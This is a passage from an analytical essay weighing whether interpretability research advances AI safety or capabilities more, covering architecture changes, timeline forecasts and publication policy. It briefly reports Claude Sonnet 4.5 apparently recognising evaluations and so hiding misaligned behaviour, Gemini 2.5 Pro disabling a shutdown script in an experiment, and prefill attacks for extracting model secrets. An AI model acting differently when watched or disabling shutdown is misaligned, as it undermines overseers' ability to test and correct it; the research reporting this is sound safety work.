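Researchers have also used interpretability to change how they train models. Potts mentions register tokens, which came from the study of transformers that process images. These models had been using patches of plain background to store information about the whole image, which disrupted their maps of where objects were. When researchers added a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input during training, the models stored the information there instead, and the maps became cleaner.

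In 2025 Anthropic researchers and their collaborators used steering vectors during fine-tuning to limit how much a model picked up unwanted traits. They found a vector for a trait such as sycophancy, then added it to the model's activations while training on data that tended to teach that trait. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training changed the weights less to produce it. After they removed the vector, the model showed less of the trait than it would have after ordinary training, and it kept most of its general ability.

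The method was meant for safety, but it could also let developers train on useful data they would otherwise discard. Intervening on a trained model can improve capabilities more directly. For example, Sunku Mohan and colleagues raised Mamba's benchmark scores by amplifying activations in the model.

Tools like these speed up iteration, because a developer who can see which trait a model is learning from a dataset needs fewer full training runs to correct that trait. These gains are hard for outsiders to trace, since a company may never report that a probe or steering vector made an experiment unnecessary.

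### Understanding as slack

A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's article described a way in which spillover could undo the work that produced it. Interpretability, on this view, buys slack, a margin of understanding that makes AI development safer, and capabilities research then uses it up:

1. Researchers come to understand something about current networks.
2. Someone uses that knowledge to design a better architecture or to build a larger model.
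3. The result is a more complicated network that researchers understand less well.

The commenter suggested two kinds of knowledge that developers might use in this way: how training signals pass through deep networks, and how to store weights with less precision. The commenter admitted that these were not great examples.

Researchers designed H3, a 2022 architecture, partly to complete the patterns that induction heads complete in transformers. At the time, the induction head was part of the best-understood circuit in language models. Two years later, Wang and colleagues had to work out again from scratch how Mamba completes the same patterns. Mamba-3 then removed the short convolution their account depends on, so researchers will have to redo part of that work.

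*Mamba-3 Part 1* predicts that designers will mostly combine recurrent layers with attention, but acknowledges that how the two interact is "not fully understood". In the developers' tests, one optional normalisation step helped such a hybrid retrieve items from long artificial texts but made it slightly worse at retrieving them from realistic ones.

Spillover from interpretability can therefore lead to architectures that the field's existing tools don't work on. How much it has contributed to this depends on what would have happened otherwise. Developers wanted recurrent layers mainly because attention takes a lot of compute on long texts, and they would have looked for alternatives even if no one had discovered induction heads. If interpretability brought hybrids forward by six months, tools that work only on transformers lost six months of use, but they lost none if hybrids would have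 arrived at the same time anyway.

Some of what researchers had learned from transformers was still useful after the architecture changed. Earlier work on transformers had shown that the ability to continue repeated patterns was worth explaining, so Wang and colleagues could test Mamba for it and look for a part that served the same function as the previous-token head.

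## Whether weak transfer limits harm as much as benefit

If a new architecture makes interpretability findings obsolete, safety researchers lose much of their work. But developers who might have used the same findings to build more capable systems lose them too. The argument has four steps:

1. Interpretability helps researchers make AI safer.
2. It also helps developers make AI more capable, as the work on induction heads did when it fed into H3 and Mamba.
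3. Both uses require knowledge that applies to the system in question.
4. A change of architecture that makes the knowledge inapplicable therefore reduces the benefit and the harm together.

If this is right, weak transfer makes interpretability research matter less, but not better or worse on balance. The third step is the most doubtful, because safety and capabilities may not depend equally on the new system.

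### An illustrative calculation

In *d0themath's shortform*, Garrett Baker, an AI safety researcher writing as d0themath, suggests time as a common unit for comparing benefit with harm. Research may bring forward a solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and it may also bring forward a catastrophe. Baker adds that almost nobody offers estimates of how much sooner either would come, even in private.

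Suppose that some research brings a solution forward by B months and dangerous AI forward by H months, provided that the architecture stays the same. Let p be the probability that the architecture changes first. If it does change, a share s of the safety value survives and a share c of the capabilities value. The expected net value is then

B(1 − p + ps) − H(1 − p + pc)

In each bracket, 1 − p covers the case where the architecture stays the same and everything counts, and the last term covers the case where the architecture changes and only a share counts.

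If s equals c, the two brackets are identical and the formula becomes (B − H)(1 − p + ps). The second factor cannot be negative, so weak transfer can shrink the net value towards zero but cannot change its sign. The sign can change if s and c differ. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with B = 10, H = 6 and p = 0.9.

| Case | s | c | Net value (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing survives | 0 | 0 | +0.40 |
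| Little survives on either side | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.76 |
| Much survives on both sides | 0.6 | 0.6 | +2.56 |
| Mostly capabilities value survives | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.94 |
| Mostly safety value survives | 0.6 | 0.1 | +5.26 |

If the architecture didn't change, the research would have a net value of +4. In the last case, the change makes the research more valuable because it removes most of the harm and leaves most of the benefit. In the case above it, the same research does net harm after the change.

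If research has a positive net value today, that value can become negative only if c/s exceeds B/H, which is about 1.7 here, and a change of architecture is fairly likely. With s = 0.1 and c = 0.6, the net value becomes negative once p rises above about 0.61.

### Capabilities gains that outlast the architecture

The main reason to expect c to be larger than s is that developers can keep benefiting from capabilities gains they made before the architecture changed. Suppose an insight into transformers makes training cheaper, and a new architecture replaces the transformer two years later. The insight no longer applies, but developers have had two years of better models, which they used to earn money for computing power and to help write the code for the new design. A deception detector from the same period does not protect against the new system unless it works on that system.

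H3 is a more direct example, because its designers used findings about transformers to create a different architecture. Findings about one architecture can therefore help people build a dangerous system with another, even if the findings don't apply to that system. This is an exception to step 3.

The gains that developers keep after an architecture changes are limited, however. If other developers would have found the same improvement a year later, the insight saved a year at most. Safety researchers can also keep some of their gains. Those who have learned to study one architecture should be quicker to study the next, and a transformer that people had good reason to trust could help check its successors.

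General insights may also transfer to new architectures better than detectors do. Hobbhahn and Chan gave superposition as an example of a risky fundamental insight. A breakthrough there could greatly improve researchers' understanding of language models, but it might also make transformers ten times cheaper to run. They thought the risk would depend on the form of the solution. A sparse coding scheme, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, seemed less likely to advance capabilities than an insight that let researchers decode superposed features throughout a transformer.

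Superposition is also one of the topics most likely to stay relevant. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind concedes that much of the field's work transfers poorly. For anyone who expects very different AI, the team suggests topics that have mattered for years and across architectures, such as superposition. Baker mostly expects a solution to superposition to do net harm, though less so if very powerful AI is near. The research most likely to transfer may therefore carry some of the greatest risks.

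Hobbhahn had earlier been more optimistic about generality in *The defender's advantage of interpretability*, which borrows an idea from biosecurity. Better ventilation protects people from many diseases and gives an attacker little help, whereas research into what viruses can do may help an attacker more. Hobbhahn argued that general interpretability methods, such as circuit analysis, resemble ventilation. A detailed understanding of one phenomenon might give defenders almost no advantage over attackers.

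Hobbhahn's example was Nanda's study of grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. Someone might use that study to make networks generalise sooner. Nanda replied that work on such small, artificial models worried him least, because any route from it to better language models would be long and indirect. Hobbhahn agreed that the study did much more for safety than for capabilities.

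The two views of generality are compatible if we distinguish methods from insights. Circuit analysis is a method for finding out what a particular network does. An insight into why networks generalise, or how they store features, can show a designer how to build a better network. Both may transfer to a new architecture, but the insight probably adds more to c.

### Cheap detectors and narrow design tricks

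The number of detectors that still work on a new architecture is the wrong measure of fragility if researchers can easily make new ones. Linear probing and steering worked on Mamba without changes to the methods, and building a refusal vector takes only a few dozen prompts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists steering and probing among the simplest and least demanding methods, to try before anything more elaborate.

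Nanda's team also thinks that interpretability contributes to safety mostly through methods. Findings about a model very different from future systems are seldom useful in themselves, but they show which methods work. On this view, s could be high even if almost no findings transfer.

This reasoning is more convincing for refusal than for deception. Anyone can write prompts that a model will refuse, but researchers can't produce real examples of deception on demand. Nanda's team says that researchers have to find natural examples of models lying before they can test a lie detector. They might have to repeat that work after a change of architecture, and developers could release the new model before the researchers finished.

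Many improvements to transformers depend on attention. The learned number that gpt-oss adds to each attention head is useless in a layer without attention weights. Better ways to record token positions also matter much less in a recurrent layer, which processes tokens in order. Potts credits careful study of transformers with revealing the limits of the original scheme, which gave each position its own fixed code, and with leading to replacements that helped make very long inputs possible.

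Potts uses position encoding schemes to answer Sutton's Bitter Lesson. Larger transformers would still have had the original scheme's limits, and the schemes that replaced it added no human knowledge about language. A design trick can therefore remain useful as models grow and still be tied to one architecture. But current hybrids keep some attention layers, so such tricks would lose their value only if developers dropped attention altogether.

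For probes and steering vectors, s is probably larger than c, because these methods transfer but offer little guidance on designing a new layer. For insights into what a layer must be able to do, such as the one behind H3, c may well be larger.

For other work, s and c may be about the same because one tool serves both purposes. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* describes a future in which developers can trace a problem in a model to its root cause and move to "intentionally designed systems". A developer with such a tool might remove a tendency to deceive or correct a weakness in mathematics. If the tool stopped working on a new architecture, the developer would lose both uses.

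### Whether to publish

Secrecy can also change the balance between harm and benefit, but reducing harm this way without also reducing benefit is difficult. Safety research is useful only if it reaches the people who build and test powerful models, and many of them also work on capabilities.

In their 2023 article on publishing, Hobbhahn and Chan recommended showing risky results to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They expected a few decisions to account for most of the impact, so five harmless minor papers would be poor evidence that a major one was safe. They also pointed out that a published tool may lose some of its safety value, because developers could train models to pass it and future models could read about it.

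Nanda favoured publishing. He wanted a large field that valued scientific understanding over higher benchmark scores, and he thought "do no harm" was an unrealistic standard. He believed that choosing the right project mattered more than deciding whether to publish, because research that would do harm if published was usually not worth doing. He expected the benefits for safety and capabilities to be closely correlated, but thought interpretability was far better on balance than most capabilities research.

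One commenter argued that the early work on transformer circuits was excellent but that publishing it was probably harmful, because it inspired the Hyena architecture. The commenter reasoned that more people work on capabilities, with stronger incentives, and that improving models seems easier than understanding them. Someone replied that the same work could draw many researchers into interpretability that helps alignment. The commenter thought invitation-only workshops could recruit them with much less risk.

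In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. He had moved from hoping for a small chance of an enormous benefit to expecting a large chance of a moderate one. His team has given up on complete reverse-engineering, which it now considers unnecessary for safety. If benefit and harm are as closely correlated as he thought in 2023, his lower expectations of benefit imply less harm too, and his case for publishing remains much as it was.

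Richard Ngo, another contributor, also supported publishing almost everything. In a discussion of the DeepMind team's change of direction, he called interpretability one of only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. He worried about the move away from fundamental science, which also seems the kind of work most likely to spill over.

Soares supported interpretability research but wanted researchers to be ready to stop sharing it publicly. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not yet near any insight that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But if the field succeeded well enough to matter, he expected it to find serious capabilities improvements before it made AI safe, so it would need to go private before it found them. He proposed that researchers from different organisations form a network, share results freely within it,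 and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

Deciding whom to admit to such a network is hard. Without the leading AI companies, its findings may never reach the systems that pose the danger, but including them means relying on a promise that conflicts with their commercial interests. When someone asked for examples of research clusters that had worked this way, a supporter of the idea could suggest little beyond keeping results within a single research group. Soares acknowledged he had no good solution and said stopping the open publication of direct capabilities research was much more urgent.

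Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, was more worried about what would happen if the field succeeded. He argued that interpretability had not improved capabilities because researchers still understood so little. To detect deception properly, he thought, they would probably have to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Since developers had found current architectures largely by guesswork, he thought this level of understanding could bring massive improvements. He wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they needed them.

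Nanda's team would object that safety does not require near-complete understanding. If so, researchers could stop well before reaching the insights Bushnaq fears. Bushnaq answers that catching deception does require near-complete understanding. The dispute will be hard to settle until someone tests a partial method on a model that is actually deceptive.

His later work moves towards the goal he described. Goodfire lists a June 2025 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler pieces. In 2026 he described using AI agents to rewrite parts of a small Qwen model as ordinary programs. One proposed test was whether agents that read these programs became better at writing language models without training. He thought the approach might work on larger models fairly soon, but doubted that anyone could turn the insight into an alignment technique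 for superintelligence without much more time. AI had also sped up his group's research but not its paper writing, so more of its results were staying in private messages, though not to keep them secret.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, doubted that interpretability deserved special concern. Any basic research on machine learning might improve capabilities, and many techniques that make networks easier to interpret make them perform worse. He thought researchers had particular reason to publish those techniques, and that it was often better not to do a project at all if it was too risky to publish.

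Developers have little reason to adopt techniques that reduce performance, so the benefit of these techniques may be as small as the harm. Avoiding risky projects altogether could also do damage if only interpretability can detect deception. A commenter on H3 doubted that interpretability was essential, arguing that other safety techniques could replace attempts to reverse-engineer networks and often did better. The reply was that anyone so pessimistic about interpretability's use for safety should be equally pessimistic about its use for capabilities.

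In 2025 Bushnaq, Nanda and Casper co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Sharkey, Chughtai and others, a public review that invites others to work on the field's unsolved problems. They may still think some results should stay private, but their co-authorship suggests that none of them considers the field as a whole too dangerous to promote.

### The case that the field does net harm

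Baker held the most negative view, calling interpretability "net-bad" in a discussion of H3 and Hyena. Baker expected people to use even an advance that was equally useful for alignment and capabilities mostly for capabilities, because alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it. At the time, Baker knew of only one new alignment method that had come from interpretability, an early form of steering vectors, and saw more and better papers that used interpretability to advance capabilities.

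One objection is that the difficulty of alignment counts in the field's favour, because a single workable solution could be worth a great deal if there are hardly any, while one more way to improve capabilities adds little if there are many. Others replied that most researchers in the field want a general understanding of networks, so it is unfair to judge the field by counting finished alignment methods. They also argued that only broad research is likely to reveal problems nobody knew to look for.

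Baker accepted that interpretability could do a lot for alignment, but expected large capabilities gains to arrive before or alongside the benefits. Baker therefore proposed studying models' values and how to influence them, because the findings would mainly help alignment. Researchers could still explore widely, as long as they published only what was relevant to a safety problem. An undated note in *d0themath's shortform* is harsher, predicting that all current attempts at mechanistic interpretability do "far more for capabilities than alignment".

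Someone who shares this view need not oppose all interpretability research. Suppose B is 6 months and H is 10 months, so the work does net harm on today's architecture. With p = 0.9, s = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the expected net value is +1.94 months. Research on detectors that are easy to rebuild could be worth doing if the architecture will probably change and the capabilities gains disappear with the old one.

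## How the length of timelines changes the answer

The timeline is the time until AI becomes powerful enough to pose the risks in question, and its length partly determines how likely the architecture is to change first. If the timeline is three years, the powerful AI will probably resemble today's language models, and much of what researchers know about transformers will apply to it. But they will have only three years to turn that knowledge into safeguards. If the timeline is 24 years, they will have time to finish the work, but the AI may have a design that nobody has thought of yet.

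### A rule of thumb for how long a design lasts

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander estimates when the next big change will come by using Lindy's Law. Under this rule of thumb, something that has already lasted A years will last at least t more with probability

P = A / (A + t)

The rule gives a 50 per cent chance of a change within a period equal to the technology's present age. The transformer is nine years old, so Alexander expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so he expects an advance of that size in about sixteen years. The rule also gives a 25 per cent chance of a change within a third of the present age, which is three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning.

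| Years from now | Chance that nothing has replaced the transformer, A = 9 (%) | Chance that nothing has replaced deep learning, A = 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 84 |
| 10 | 47 | 62 |
| 24 | 27 | 40 |

Alexander argues against people who dismiss AI risk because they think language models will never lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Even if they are right, he says, the new paradigm that AGI requires could arrive within a few years. By the same figures, interpretability work on transformers has a one in four chance of being overtaken within three years.

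Alexander expects the next paradigm to arrive sooner than the rule predicts. He argues that fields usually attract more researchers as they age, which keeps the gaps between advances roughly constant even as the easy discoveries run out, and that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate.

### How far to trust the rule

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander defends the rule as the right default in "conditions of true ignorance". His example is a geyser that, according to a sign, last erupted 100,000 years ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about it has little reason to expect an eruption that afternoon.

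The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in 1993. Gott reasoned that an observer has no special place in a thing's lifetime, so the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between its beginning and its end. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, showed that this reasoning holds only while the observer doesn't know the thing's age. Once the age A is known, the probability of lasting t more years is

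P = Π(A + t) / Π(A)

where Π(x) is the chance, on everything the observer knew beforehand, that such a thing lasts at least x years. This equals A/(A + t) only if Π(x) falls in proportion to 1/x. If the observer already knows that a thing lasts exactly 20 years, then at age nine it has 11 left, and the rule is no help.

Caves gives an example from baseball. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10 per cent chance of winning by 2005. Assuming instead that they had a one in 30 chance each year, about the same as any other team, gives 26 per cent. They won in 2005, which is only weak evidence for the higher estimate, but that estimate was based on relevant knowledge that Gott's rule leaves out. Caves concludes that the rule suits only things with no identifiable time scale.

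AI research may have such a time scale. The transformer is the only landmark on Alexander's list since 2010 that was a change of architecture. One change in 16 years suggests a constant rate of 1/16 a year, so the chance of no further change in t years is e^(−t/16). This is 83 per cent over 3 years, 54 per cent over 10 and 22 per cent over 24. These figures are fairly close to the rule's figures for the transformer, so the choice of formula matters little here, although a single past change is weak evidence for either.

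What counts as a change matters far more. For other landmarks on Alexander's list, the rule gives neural networks about an 88 per cent chance of lasting another ten years, chatbots 29 per cent and written reasoning 17 per cent. If replacing most of a model's attention layers with recurrent ones counts as a new architecture, the change has already happened in some of the largest open models.

The right age to use therefore depends on the tool. Nine years suits attention maps, but a linear probe can work on any neural network, so the figure for it should be much higher.

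The rule also wrongly treats the timeline and the architecture as independent. If very powerful AI arrives in three years, the most likely reason is that today's designs were good enough. If it takes 24 years, they probably were not. So the true chance of a change in architecture is probably below 25 per cent for the short timeline and above 73 per cent for the long one. Alexander describes a possible mechanism, in which the leading companies have little reason to gamble on a new paradigm as long as larger language models keep improving. If progress stalls, they will spend a few months trying existing proposals and then continue from where they stopped.

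Hybrid models are a partial exception. Developers added recurrent layers to save memory and computing power, even though larger transformers were still improving. So efficiency alone can lead to changes that break some interpretability tools.

### The sign of the net value

These probabilities can go into the formula for net value, which weighs the months by which research brings forward a solution to alignment (B) against the months by which it brings forward dangerous AI (H). In the invented case where most of what survives a change is capabilities value (B = 10, H = 6, s = 0.1 and c = 0.6), the net value is 4 − 6.6p months, where p is the chance that the architecture changes first.

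| Years until powerful AI | p if replacing the transformer counts | Net value (months) | p if only replacing deep learning counts | Net value (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | +2.4 | 0.16 | +3.0 |
| 10 | 0.53 | +0.5 | 0.38 | +1.5 |
| 24 | 0.73 | −0.8 | 0.60 | about 0 |

The same research is worth doing if timelines are short and does net harm if they are long. It goes from worthwhile to harmful at about 14 years if replacing the transformer counts as a change in architecture, and at about 25 years if only replacing deep learning counts.

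Baker likewise thinks that solving superposition looks better the nearer AGI is. The calculation gives the same result only because of the assumption that a change of architecture reduces safety value much more than capabilities value.

It also assumes that all the safety value arrives in time. If three years are left, a detector that needs five years of development will be too late to help, while an insight into cheaper training may already be in use. At p = 0.25, the research does net harm unless at least 70 per cent of its safety value arrives before the AI does. Baker's argument therefore works best for research that is nearly ready to use.

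### When more time helps

Long timelines could instead make the research look better, because s and H may change. Researchers with 24 years have time to rebuild their tools for a new architecture, which raises s. H may also fall, because other developers would probably have found the same insight in the meantime. If s rises to 0.6 and H falls from 6 months to 3, the net value at p = 0.73 is +5.0 months, about twice the figure for the three-year timeline.

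A small speed-up also matters less when there is more time. Losing six months shortens a three-year timeline by a sixth, but a 24-year one by only about 2 per cent. But this alone cannot change whether the net value is positive or negative, because finding a solution ten months earlier also matters less.

Whether researchers can rebuild their tools depends less on the length of the whole timeline than on the time between the last major architecture change and the arrival of powerful AI. If the transformer is first replaced within the next 24 years, the rule of thumb implies that this is as likely to happen in the first five years as in the other nineteen. An early replacement would leave plenty of time to study the new design. But the rule gives new designs a short life expectancy, so the replacement might soon be replaced too.

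The gap between inventing a design and using it at full scale may also shrink. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies were scaling up. They now have the computing power, so a company that bet on a new design in 2030 could quickly train a very large model with it. Elhage and colleagues published their interpretability framework for transformer circuits in 2021, four years after the transformer appeared. A similar delay after the next change could leave interpretability researchers without working tools when the first powerful systems arrive, even if timelines are long.

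### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median date for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, was 2047.

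In the example above, work on transformers is worthwhile only if AGI arrives within about 14 years, or by about 2040. On the experts' dates, the chance of that is only about one in four, assuming AGI arrives this century. The sceptical view of such work would therefore be more likely to be right.

The relevant timeline may be shorter, for two reasons. First, the survey's definition is demanding, and a system could be dangerous long before it outperformed professionals in every occupation. Second, the panel's short-term forecasts have been cautious. The panel predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The median forecasts for experts and superforecasters were about three and a half hours, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

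A forecasting group, some of whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects faster progress. Its milestone is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In 2026 one member gave this a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035, assuming that only technical limits slow development. This milestone is easier to reach than the panel's, but reaching it could speed up research on new AI designs.

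Wentworth linked the timeline directly to the architecture. At the end of 2024, he expected AI that could improve itself without human help in two or three years if the new reasoning models would soon be able to do so. Otherwise, he thought AI was probably still one advance the size of the transformer away, and about ten years seemed reasonable. He leaned towards the second case without much confidence, and expected it to bring an AI winter, a slump in interest and funding, within a year or so. No such winter followed in 2025 or 2026, which counts somewhat against that case.

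The timeline matters more under Wentworth's two cases than under the rule of thumb. In the short case, the architecture hardly changes, so p is close to 0 and the net value in the example is +4 months. In the long case, a change is almost certain, so p is close to 1 and the net value is −2.6 months, compared with +0.5 under the rule for the same ten years. Someone who accepts Wentworth's division should expect net harm from such research only if the long case has a probability above about 61 per cent.

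Wentworth also pointed out that findings can lose their relevance without a change of architecture. If a reasoning model in effect simulates a society of people talking to one another, its tokens relate to its effects on the world very differently than an older language model's do. Researchers might then correctly explain how the model chooses its next token and still know little about what the whole system will do.

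### When AI does the research

AI agents can already do some of the trial and error involved in designing neural networks. Andrej Karpathy built a small demonstration in which a language model edits a training program, runs it for five minutes on one graphics chip and measures how well the trained network predicts text. It keeps the edit if the score improves and otherwise reverses it. An agent running nonstop could do up to 288 such tests a day on one chip. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) turns this loop into a reinforcement-learning problem, with the aim of discovering new architectures.

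*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) tests agents on nine goals for making language models more efficient while keeping their quality above a set standard. It found that discoveries for one goal could serve as starting points in searches for another, and that combining selected ideas could improve a model's quality. This shows that automated discoveries can build on one another, but the benchmark does not measure scientific novelty. Steady gains in efficiency could lead to more hybrids without producing anything as new as the transformer.

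Short tests may also favour changes that don't last. A five-minute run would miss the kind of damage that the Qwen Team saw only later in training.

If AI doubled the pace of design research, though, ten years would contain as much research as 20 years do at the present pace. Under the rule, the transformer's chance of lasting ten years would fall from 47 per cent to 31 per cent. Timelines would also shorten, so researchers could face a new architecture and an early deadline at the same time.

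Automation could help safety researchers adapt their tools with less effort. An agent could do well at a search like the one for the right matrix to edit in Mamba, since it can check whether each edit changes the answer as intended. Fitting linear maps between models and training sparse autoencoders also give an agent scores to try to improve. Nanda's team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers have made some kinds of investigation systematic enough for agents to carry out.

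Work on deception is harder to automate this way because real examples are scarce. An agent that used artificial examples might produce a lie detector that works only on them.

In terms of the formula, automation helps only if it raises s at least as much as it raises p and c. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will get a tenfold speed-up from AI before most areas of safety research do. One commenter suggested that this is because investors want to use automation for capabilities as early as possible. If the forecast is right, new architectures would start arriving faster some time before tools for studying them did.

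### Simple methods for a short timeline

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind calls its approach pragmatic interpretability. It wants its research to pay off within about ten years and particularly values work that pays off within two to five. The team considers such short timelines plausible and thinks researchers have the best chance of influencing the outcome if timelines are short. In that case, it also expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current language models.

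Each project has a practical goal for future systems and a task on today's models that stands in for it. Researchers first try the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading a model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if these fail. For open-ended exploration, the team aims to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working.

Its leading example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers found that its rate of misaligned behaviour on their existing tests had dropped to zero, apparently because the model recognised the tests. When they subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one. Nanda's team acknowledges that the vector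 might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but doubts that this happened.

This kind of method suits a short timeline. It was ready when developers needed it, and a researcher could quickly make the same vector for a new architecture, as long as the model had activations to steer. The team had less success with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. It now thinks it would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks than by measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations. It had expected probes built from sparse features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of the field, also reports that such features generally did no better than simpler methods on practical tasks, including lie detection.

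Some of the team's simplest methods don't look inside the model. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script in an experiment, the researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused by conflicting instructions. They changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, and it always complied. This method would work on any architecture that reasons in words but would fail on a model that reasoned in vectors. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but it is so unsure what they will look like that it finds them hard to study productively now. If developers adopted them suddenly, researchers who had waited to study them would start late.

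The team accepts that anyone who expects AGI to be wildly different from language models should be less enthusiastic about its approach, but says the same applies to nearly all experimental safety research. It still thinks that studying the most advanced models available is a fairly robust strategy, because the research can follow the models as they change.

### The case against short-term payoffs

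Ngo objected to choosing research by its expected payoff. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that they would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. Rohin Shah, who also works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and thought that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could decide whether a catastrophe happens. Ngo did not deny that such work might reduce the risk, but thought it would need luck and could do harm.

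The two positions suit different timelines. Ngo's examples took decades to have their full effect, so they are little help to someone who expects dangerous AI in three years. Shah's argument is weaker over 24 years, because many small improvements to current models could all become irrelevant at once. Nanda's team agrees that part of the field should do curiosity-driven science, though its members disagree about how much. They recommend the pragmatic approach to most additional researchers because they think basic science already attracts more than its share.

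Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) replied to the team with a story about lenses. Around 1600, Venetian glassmakers were making spectacles, a valuable, practical product. Galileo used the same glass to build telescopes and impressed the Venetian senate by showing distant ships. He then turned his telescope on the sky, where it had no practical use, and found moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks that AI, as a second example of intelligence that people can take apart, offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is. When a reader pointed out that Galileo was pursuing a question about the Earth's place in the universe rather than idle curiosity, Bau agreed and revised the story.

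Galileo's example supports both sides. He depended on lenses that other people had made for practical reasons, and he made his discovery soon after the telescope was invented. Basic science does not always need a long timeline, but nobody could have scheduled that discovery.

Another critic argued in 2026 that pragmatic interpretability combines the disadvantages of two approaches. Researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but still have to compete on practical tasks with simpler methods that skip this work. Researchers then tend to stop work that improves understanding without outperforming those methods. This would matter most on a long timeline, because that understanding might carry over to the next architecture.

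The method that works best on today's models can also fail on more capable ones with the same architecture. In a prefill attack, a researcher writes the beginning of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. Nanda's team found that this was one of the best ways to extract secrets from models. A commenter expected it to fail on more capable models that were checking for it, and proposed training current models to recognise the attack so that researchers can test now whether it still works. Nanda supported building models for such narrow tests, but doubted that open-ended study of them would reveal much about real models.

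One reader instead concluded that if timelines are too short to do the research, some researchers could work on policies that would gain more time. A delay would give both pragmatic and fundamental research more time, though it would also give designers more time to replace the transformer.

### Deeper understanding for a long timeline

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal of understanding neural networks completely. Gao argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers should look for knowledge that applies beyond them. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting which changes will break it. Gao compares working without that knowledge to changing a program's settings at random until it runs, with no idea when it will stop running again.

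As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits. The circuit published in 2022 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. In models that Gao and colleagues trained to have sparse connections, about six channels and neurons were enough to explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The comparison is imperfect because Gao's team built the new models to be easy to understand. The result is also at least as much about a training method as about existing transformers, and a finding about training could transfer differently from a circuit. Gao's next target is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, so the programme still needs a lot of time.

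A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large AI system in mind, and that fully answering even one question requires checking that nothing hidden elsewhere in the system contradicts the answer. The commenter still wanted work toward complete understanding to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different systems. Another commenter considered an approach promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. By that standard, the case for pursuing complete understanding is weak if AI arrives in three years and much stronger if it takes 24.

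*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that the pragmatic and ambitious camps are each right about something important and each miss something. According to the paper, the pragmatic camp is right that research has to be grounded in models' actual behaviour and in data.

General theory, such as the work on natural abstractions, depends most on a long timeline. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to turn their theory into an image editor whose controls would match human concepts. It did not work very well, and they called the project a major mistake because the failure taught them so little. In 2024 they estimated that they would have to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. If the theory succeeded, it could apply to architectures that no one has invented yet, but on a timeline of a few years, tools based on it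 probably would not be ready.

### Testing results on several architectures

Researchers who are unsure of the timeline can test each important result on more than one architecture. For example, after building a deception probe for a transformer, they could repeat the work on a hybrid and a diffusion model and record how much new data and labour each required. They would still have the original probe if the timeline turned out to be short, and if it turned out to be long, they would know which parts of the method had survived a change of architecture and how much work the next change might involve.

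A test of transfer is most useful when its result could change the decision to do the research. In the example, with p = 0.25 and c = 0.6, the net value is positive whatever s is, so the test would not change the decision. With p = 0.73, the net value is negative if s is below about 0.21 and positive if it is above, so the decision would depend on whether a tenth or a third of a tool's safety value survives.

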